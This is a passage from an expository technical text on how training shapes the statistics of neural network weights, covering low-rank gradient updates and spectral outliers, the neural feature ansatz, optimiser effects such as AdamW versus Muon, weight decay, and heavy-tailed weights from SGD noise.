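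where W₀ is the initial matrix, η is the step size divided by the batch size, and the sum runs over all the examples used so far. Every row of the change is therefore a weighted sum of inputs. In a convolutional layer the inputs are image patches, because the gradient adds up error times patch over all positions in the image.

If the errors were random and unrelated to the inputs, the covariance of the change across rows would be proportional to E[xx^T], which contains the average product of every pair of inputs. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so their weights would change together. If two adjacent pixels had a correlation of 0.9 and training added as much variance as the initial weights had, the correlation between their trained weights would be 0.45. With only a tenth as much added variance, it would be 0.08.

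Real errors depend on the inputs, which changes the prediction. In a linear model that learns y = w*·x from zero weights, the weight along an input direction with variance λ is (1 − e^(−λt)) times its final value after training time t. If two directions have variances of 10 and 0.1, their weights reach 63% and 1% of their final values at t = 0.1, and 100% and 95% at t = 30. The effect of input variance on the weights is therefore strongest early in training and fades if the model converges.

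The evidence fits this account best in early layers. In Guth and colleagues' scattering network with seven hidden layers, the principal components of a layer's input preserved accuracy nearly as well as the eigenvectors of the weight covariance. They also captured nearly as much of the weights' variance, and far more than random directions did. The match was worse in deeper layers, where the labels matter more. Guth and Ménard's network trained on random labels had the same spatial eigenvectors as networks trained on true labels, which also suggests that this part of the structure comes from the images.

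The inputs don't fully explain the covariances in trained filters. If all pixels vary together, random errors would produce only positive covariances, but trained filters also have negative covariances between weights on opposite sides of the centre. The negative covariances require errors that depend more on differences between pixels than on their sum.

### How low-rank updates create outliers

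An update from a single example, δx^T, has rank one. At the start of training, the average over many examples is also almost rank one, even though such an average could have high rank. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) proves this for the first layer of a two-layer network that learns a regression task from Gaussian inputs.

Let aᵢ be the outgoing weight of unit i. The first update to this unit's incoming weights is proportional to

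aᵢ Σ y σ′(wᵢ·x) x,

where y is the label, σ′ is the slope of the activation function, and the sum runs over the examples. The slope differs from unit to unit. If we replace it with its average, every unit receives the same vector, Σ yx, multiplied by its own aᵢ, and a matrix of this form has rank one. Ba and colleagues show that the remainder is small: relative to the gradient's largest singular value, it shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n examples.

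This rank-one signal appears in the spectrum only if it is large enough. By the earlier rule for added components, a signal of strength θ = 2 in a square matrix whose bulk ends at 2 produces an outlier at θ + 1/θ = 2.5. If θ = 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1, there is no outlier, and the leading singular vector is nearly orthogonal to the signal's direction. Since θ is proportional to the step size, halving the step that gave θ = 2 reduces θ to 1, and the outlier disappears into the bulk.

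The outlier's distance from the bulk also depends on the shape of the matrix. If ψ is the number of units divided by the number of inputs, the bulk ends at 1 + √ψ, the threshold is ψ^(1/4), and the outlier lies at √((1 + θ²)(ψ + θ²))/θ. With four times as many units as inputs, a signal with θ = 2 produces an outlier at 3.16, only 5% above the edge at 3. In a square matrix, the same signal produces an outlier 25% above the edge.

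A network's weights can have an outlier even if the network has learned little. These formulas hold when the step size stays fixed as the network grows. Ba and colleagues prove that the features after such a step are better than random ones, but a linear readout of them can't beat the best linear model of the raw inputs. Beating it takes a much larger step, which grows with the square root of the number of units and changes the weights by as much as their initial size. For some target functions, one step of that size is enough.

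The calculation extends roughly to classification. With ten classes, the output errors form a ten-dimensional vector whose entries sum to zero, so the first update has a rank of about nine. That is close to the ten clear outliers in AlexNet's second fully connected layer. But Nishikawa and colleagues counted 95 to 112 outliers in a smaller CIFAR-10 network, so later updates must add more directions.

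Some early outliers may be unrelated to the task. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the inputs to a hidden layer share a large positive mean. For 512 ReLU units with independent standard normal inputs, the mean square of their outputs is about 82 along the direction in which all units are equally active, and 0.34 along any perpendicular direction. Until the offsets b remove the average error, updates will favour the first direction.

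### Adding a signal or stretching the initial weights

In the first training step that Ba and colleagues analyze, a unit's incoming weights change in proportion to its outgoing weight, which is independent of the initial incoming weights. Training could also stretch the initial weights by multiplying every unit's weight along some input direction v by the same factor s.

These cases look the same in the spectrum. In a large square matrix, a stretch by s produces an outlier in the same place as an independent signal of strength θ = √(s² − 1). For example, a stretch of 2.24 and an added signal with θ = 2 both produce an outlier at 2.5. A stretch of less than 1.41 produces no outlier. We can distinguish the cases by comparing the trained weights with the initial ones. All the units' weights along v form a vector, and stretching leaves its direction unchanged, so the cosine between the vectors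 before and after training is 1. With an added signal of θ = 2, the cosine is 0.45.

Guth and colleagues made this comparison for a 512-unit layer of their CIFAR-10 scattering network. They followed the weights along each principal axis of the final covariance and found that SGD mainly stretched them. The leading axes grew first, and the cosines stayed fairly close to 1. Individual units moved outward along almost straight lines. SGD therefore changed the covariance but left the initial Gaussian draw almost intact, so whitening the trained weights nearly recovered the random initial matrix. That would explain why these networks still work with new weights drawn from a Gaussian with the learned covariance.

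A two-layer linear network shows when each case should occur. Let w be a unit's incoming weight along a useful direction and a its outgoing weight. Early in training, w grows at a rate proportional to a, and a grows at the same rate times w, so

w(t) = w₀ cosh(gt) + a₀ sinh(gt),

where g measures how strongly the data favour this direction. If a₀ is much smaller than w₀, the incoming weight grows in proportion to its own initial value, which is stretching. If a₀ is larger, or if the outgoing weights are frozen as in the theory of Ba and colleagues, the change follows a₀ and looks like an added signal. The scattering network has many layers and a nonlinear activation function, so this is only a plausible reason for its behaviour.

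### Lazy and rich training

If updates cause the departures, networks whose weights move farther should depart more from Gaussian statistics. Thamm and colleagues varied this distance in their 512-unit CIFAR-10 classifier by multiplying the network's output scores by a factor α before converting them to probabilities, and dividing the loss by α². As in the similar experiment by Staats and colleagues, a large α keeps the weights close to their initial values. Researchers call this lazy training and call the opposite rich training.

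Thamm and colleagues tested whether the network was lazy by replacing it with its linear approximation around the initial weights of the second hidden layer. This should hardly affect a lazy network's accuracy. The approximation was almost as accurate as the full network for α above 1, but much less accurate for α below 1.

| Training | α | Test accuracy | Singular values of the second hidden layer | Non-random singular vectors |
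|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.5 | 52.7% | most large values | at both ends of the spectrum |
| Typical | 1 | 55.2% | some large values | at the upper end |
| Lazy | 5 | 50.4% | almost unchanged | none |

Visible structure increases with how far the weights move, as the theory of low-rank updates predicts. Accuracy does not follow the same order, since the rich network has the most structure but only the second-best accuracy. The 2.5-point gap between the rich and typical networks exceeds the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set, which is about half a point for each network. Departure from randomness is therefore a better measure of how far training has moved the weights than of how well the network performs.

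### The neural feature ansatz

The arguments so far explain why updates have few directions, but not which directions remain after a full training run. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that a layer's weights become large along the input directions to which the network's output is most sensitive, a hypothesis they call the neural feature ansatz.

For a network with a single output f, the ansatz compares two matrices. One is W^T W, which is proportional to the covariance across rows. The other is the average gradient outer product,

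G = (1/n) Σ (∂f/∂x)(∂f/∂x)^T,

where x is the layer's input and the sum runs over n training examples. The ansatz holds if the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treated as long vectors, is close to 1.

Some similarity between W^T W and the gradient matrix is automatic. Because ∂f/∂x = W^T ∂f/∂h, the gradient matrix equals W^T K W, where K is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to h. The two matrices would be equal if K were the identity.

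Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, measured how much of the agreement arises without any alignment between K and the weights. They trained a network on independent Gaussian inputs with the target x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁, which depends only on the first five inputs, and found a similarity of 0.93. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the similarity fell to 0.53, so more than half of the original similarity would arise without that alignment.

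This experiment also shows that the covariance of the weights need not come from the inputs. The inputs were isotropic, yet after training W^T W resembled the target's gradient matrix. In that matrix, each of the five relevant inputs has a diagonal entry of 2. Inputs two places apart on the cycle have an off-diagonal entry of 1, because both multiply the same third input. All entries for irrelevant inputs are zero.

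Beaglehole and colleagues explain the alignment by looking at the first moments of training. Let X contain the layer's inputs, one per row, let D be a diagonal matrix of the errors at the network's output, and let 𝒦 contain the inner product of ∂f/∂h for every pair of examples. Considering only the change in the weights, W^T W and G start to grow in proportion to

X^T D 𝒦 D X and X^T D 𝒦² D X.

The two expressions differ only by a power of 𝒦, and 𝒦 and 𝒦² have the same eigenvectors. Both begin and end with the inputs, as the formula for SGD updates requires. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the similarity between the two expressions approaches 1 for infinitely wide networks and inputs spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere.

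As random matrix theory predicted, the similarity at the start of training was lower on a dataset built so that X^T X conflicts with the errors. Gradient descent therefore tends to produce this alignment on ordinary data, with known exceptions.

The ansatz can also be stated using only the weight change W − W₀, which leaves out the initial weights. This version was tested on fully connected networks trained on six image datasets, a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10 and a small GPT-style language model trained on Shakespeare. It held more strongly than the original throughout training, especially early on and in deeper layers. The original can fail when the initialisation is large, because W^T W is still close to the identity.

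A modified optimiser also controlled directly how far the weights moved, by giving each layer's update a fixed length whatever the size of the gradient. When the first layer moved fast and the others slowly, the similarity rose close to 1 at every initialisation scale tested, and W^T W matched the target's structure much better. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the clearest results come from the artificial task with five relevant inputs.

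### What the optimiser changes

Changing the optimiser alters the spectrum of the updates, so it also tests whether low-rank updates cause low-rank weights. Developers train most language models with AdamW, which divides each entry of the gradient by an estimate of its recent size. Muon, a newer optimiser, instead takes the running average of a whole matrix's gradients, U diag(s) V^T, and replaces it with approximately UV^T, which makes all the singular values about 1. Each row of Muon's update is still a combination of inputs, but the gradients' strongest directions no longer dominate it.

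An AdamW step can increase a weight matrix's largest singular value much more than a Muon step with nearly the same Frobenius norm. In *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, Goyal and Ramkumar (2026) trained 12-layer language models on 0.8 billion tokens, with a learning rate of 0.0018 for AdamW and 0.05 for Muon. Without warm-up, AdamW's first step would move every weight up or down by the full learning rate, so in a 768-by-768 attention matrix the step would have a Frobenius norm of 1.38. A full-rank Muon step would have a norm of 1.39 but add at most 0.05 to any singular value. If the gradient has rank one, the AdamW step can add as much as 1.38 to a single singular value. For comparison, a random matrix of this size has a largest singular value of about 1.1 if its weights have a standard deviation of 0.02.

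Goyal and Ramkumar tracked the effective rank of the weights, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values normalized to sum to 1. AdamW reduced it heavily and Muon did not, which agrees with the earlier result of *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025). They also built variants of Muon that raise only some singular values of the update to 1. The variants that raise only the largest ones make the update even more concentrated than AdamW's, and they produced the weights with the lowest effective rank. Since the variants differ only in which singular values they raise, this is good evidence that the spectrum of the weights follows the spectrum of the updates.

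The link between a flat spectrum and performance is weaker. In the language models, raising all but the few largest singular values of the updates gave a validation loss of 3.309, close to Muon's 3.280 and below AdamW's 3.396. Raising only the largest 1% gave 3.875. In a small CIFAR-10 network, many of the updates' singular values exceed 1, so setting only the largest to 1 shrinks them. The trained weights then had a much flatter spectrum than with SGD, even when accuracy fell most of the way back to SGD's level. Goyal and Ramkumar conclude that shrinking the updates' largest singular values keeps the weights' spectrum flat but does not cause Muon's lower loss.

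Other comparisons find an effect in the same direction using different measures. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), query, key and value matrices kept a higher stable rank under Muon than under Adam, the optimiser AdamW is based on. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) reports less concentrated spectra under Muon in every layer of a network that classifies 3D shapes.

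Stable rank can change much more than effective rank because it depends heavily on the largest singular value. A random 768-by-768 matrix has a stable rank of about 192 and an effective rank of about 618. Adding one outlier at 2.5 times the edge of the bulk lowers the stable rank to about 32 but the effective rank only to 616. A large drop in stable rank may therefore come from a single direction, whereas a large drop in effective rank requires a change in much of the spectrum.

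The optimiser's effect on stable rank also depends on the task. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) found that AdamW collapsed the stable rank of a small language model trained on Shakespeare, while Muon preserved it and reached a lower loss. In an image transformer of matching size trained on CIFAR-10, AdamW performed better than Muon. It did not collapse the rank there, possibly because the image gradients were less concentrated to begin with.

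Updates with exactly equal singular values may not be ideal. Muon usually approximates UV^T with a few matrix multiplications, so the update's singular values are scattered around 1. *HTMuon* (2026) reports that small LLaMA-style models reached lower perplexity with this approximation than when UV^T was computed exactly, apparently because the approximation gives less weight to noisy directions.

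### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Under AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, only 37% of each initial weight remains after 10,000 steps. Gradients keep restoring the directions that reduce the loss, while the rest of the initial noise fades. Weight decay can therefore reveal structure without strengthening it. For example, the signal of strength 0.8 is hidden when the matrix's bulk ends at 2. If weight decay halves the noise while gradients hold the signal at 0.8, the bulk's edge falls to 1 and an outlier appears at 1.11.

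The shrinking weak components in Gavrikov and Keuper's ResNet-9 are consistent with the effect of weight decay. But weight decay can't be the only cause of the departures, because Fortuin and colleagues found them in networks trained without it.

Direct comparisons are scarce. In Goyal and Ramkumar's language models, AdamW reached a loss of 3.396 with weight decay and 3.397 without it. The spectra could still differ, because a network can perform equally well with or without leftover noise in directions that its inputs rarely use.

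### Power-law tails from SGD noise

The causes above concern how weights vary together. The randomness of SGD might also explain heavy tails in single weights. A one-weight model shows how. At each step, the weight changes from w to

w′ = (1 − ηa)w + b,

where a is the curvature of the loss on the current batch, η is now the ordinary step size, and b is random noise with light tails. Suppose a is 0.8 or 2.4 with equal probability. With η = 1, each step multiplies the weight by 0.2 or by −1.4. It usually shrinks over time, but a run of steps with a = 2.4 makes it grow. A run of k such steps has a probability of 2^(−k) and multiplies the weight by 1.4^k in size, so the probability of a value larger than t falls roughly as a power of t.

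The exact power, called the tail index, is the positive number κ for which the average of |1 − ηa|^κ is 1. For a Student-t distribution, the tail index equals ν. At η = 1, the average of 0.2² and 1.4² is (0.04 + 1.96)/2 = 1, so the tail index is 2 and the variance is infinite.

| Step size η | Multipliers | Tail index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 and −0.2 | no power law |
| 0.9 | 0.28 and −1.16 | 4.7 |
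| 1.0 | 0.2 and −1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.12 and −1.64 | 1.3 |

At η = 0.5, every step shrinks the existing weight, so the average stays below 1 for every positive κ and the power law vanishes.

Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, proved the corresponding result for linear regression. With d Gaussian inputs of variance σ² and batches of size B, the variance of the weights becomes infinite above a step size of

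2B/(σ²(d + B + 1)).

For 100 inputs of variance 1, this critical step is about 0.02 with a batch size of 1 and 0.33 with a batch size of 20. Larger steps, smaller batches, more inputs and higher curvature all make the tails heavier. Below the critical step, the tails still follow a power law, but with finite variance. The power law persists because the Gaussian inputs occasionally produce very large values of a. Pixel values are bounded, so in a linear model of images a small enough step would remove the power law, as in the table.

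They also tested neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In fully connected networks, the estimated tail index of every layer fell as the ratio of step size to batch size rose. In an 11-layer VGG, it fell clearly in layers 2 to 8, while layers 1, 9 and 10 looked Gaussian. The fully connected networks all trained for 10,000 steps regardless of batch size, whereas in Martin and Mahoney's experiment with batch size, smaller batches also meant more updates.

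The estimates are harder to interpret, because a tail index below 2 shows that a layer's weights are not Gaussian but does not show that they follow a power law. The method assumes that the weights are independent draws from a stable distribution, and every stable distribution except the Gaussian has infinite variance. It estimates the tail index by comparing the typical size of single weights with that of sums of many weights. Independent Laplace weights have no power-law tail, but with sums of 100 weights the method would give them an index of about 1.8.

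The theory also gives the distribution of one weight over many training runs with a constant step size, whereas a histogram shows all the weights of one network at one moment. Most training, however, ends with small steps. In the one-weight model, lowering η from 1 to 0.5 quickly removes the heavy tail, because each later step multiplies an extreme weight by a factor of magnitude at most 0.6. Fortuin and colleagues cut their step size to a hundredth of its initial value before measuring, so their heavy-tailed weights probably have another cause, unless the extreme weights lay in directions where the loss is almost flat.

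Adaptive optimisers also weaken the effect. When Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues replaced SGD with RMSProp, a forerunner of Adam, most of the estimated tail indices in their regression problem returned to about 2, the Gaussian value. SGD noise is therefore unlikely to cause extreme weights in language models trained with AdamW.

Even where SGD noise produces heavy-tailed weights, it may not explain heavy-tailed spectra, because either property can occur without the other, as described earlier. In a VGG16 layer, shuffling the entries ruled out large individual weights as the cause of the spectral tail. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues nevertheless treat the heavy-tailed spectra that Martin and Mahoney measured as a sign that the weights are heavy-tailed too.
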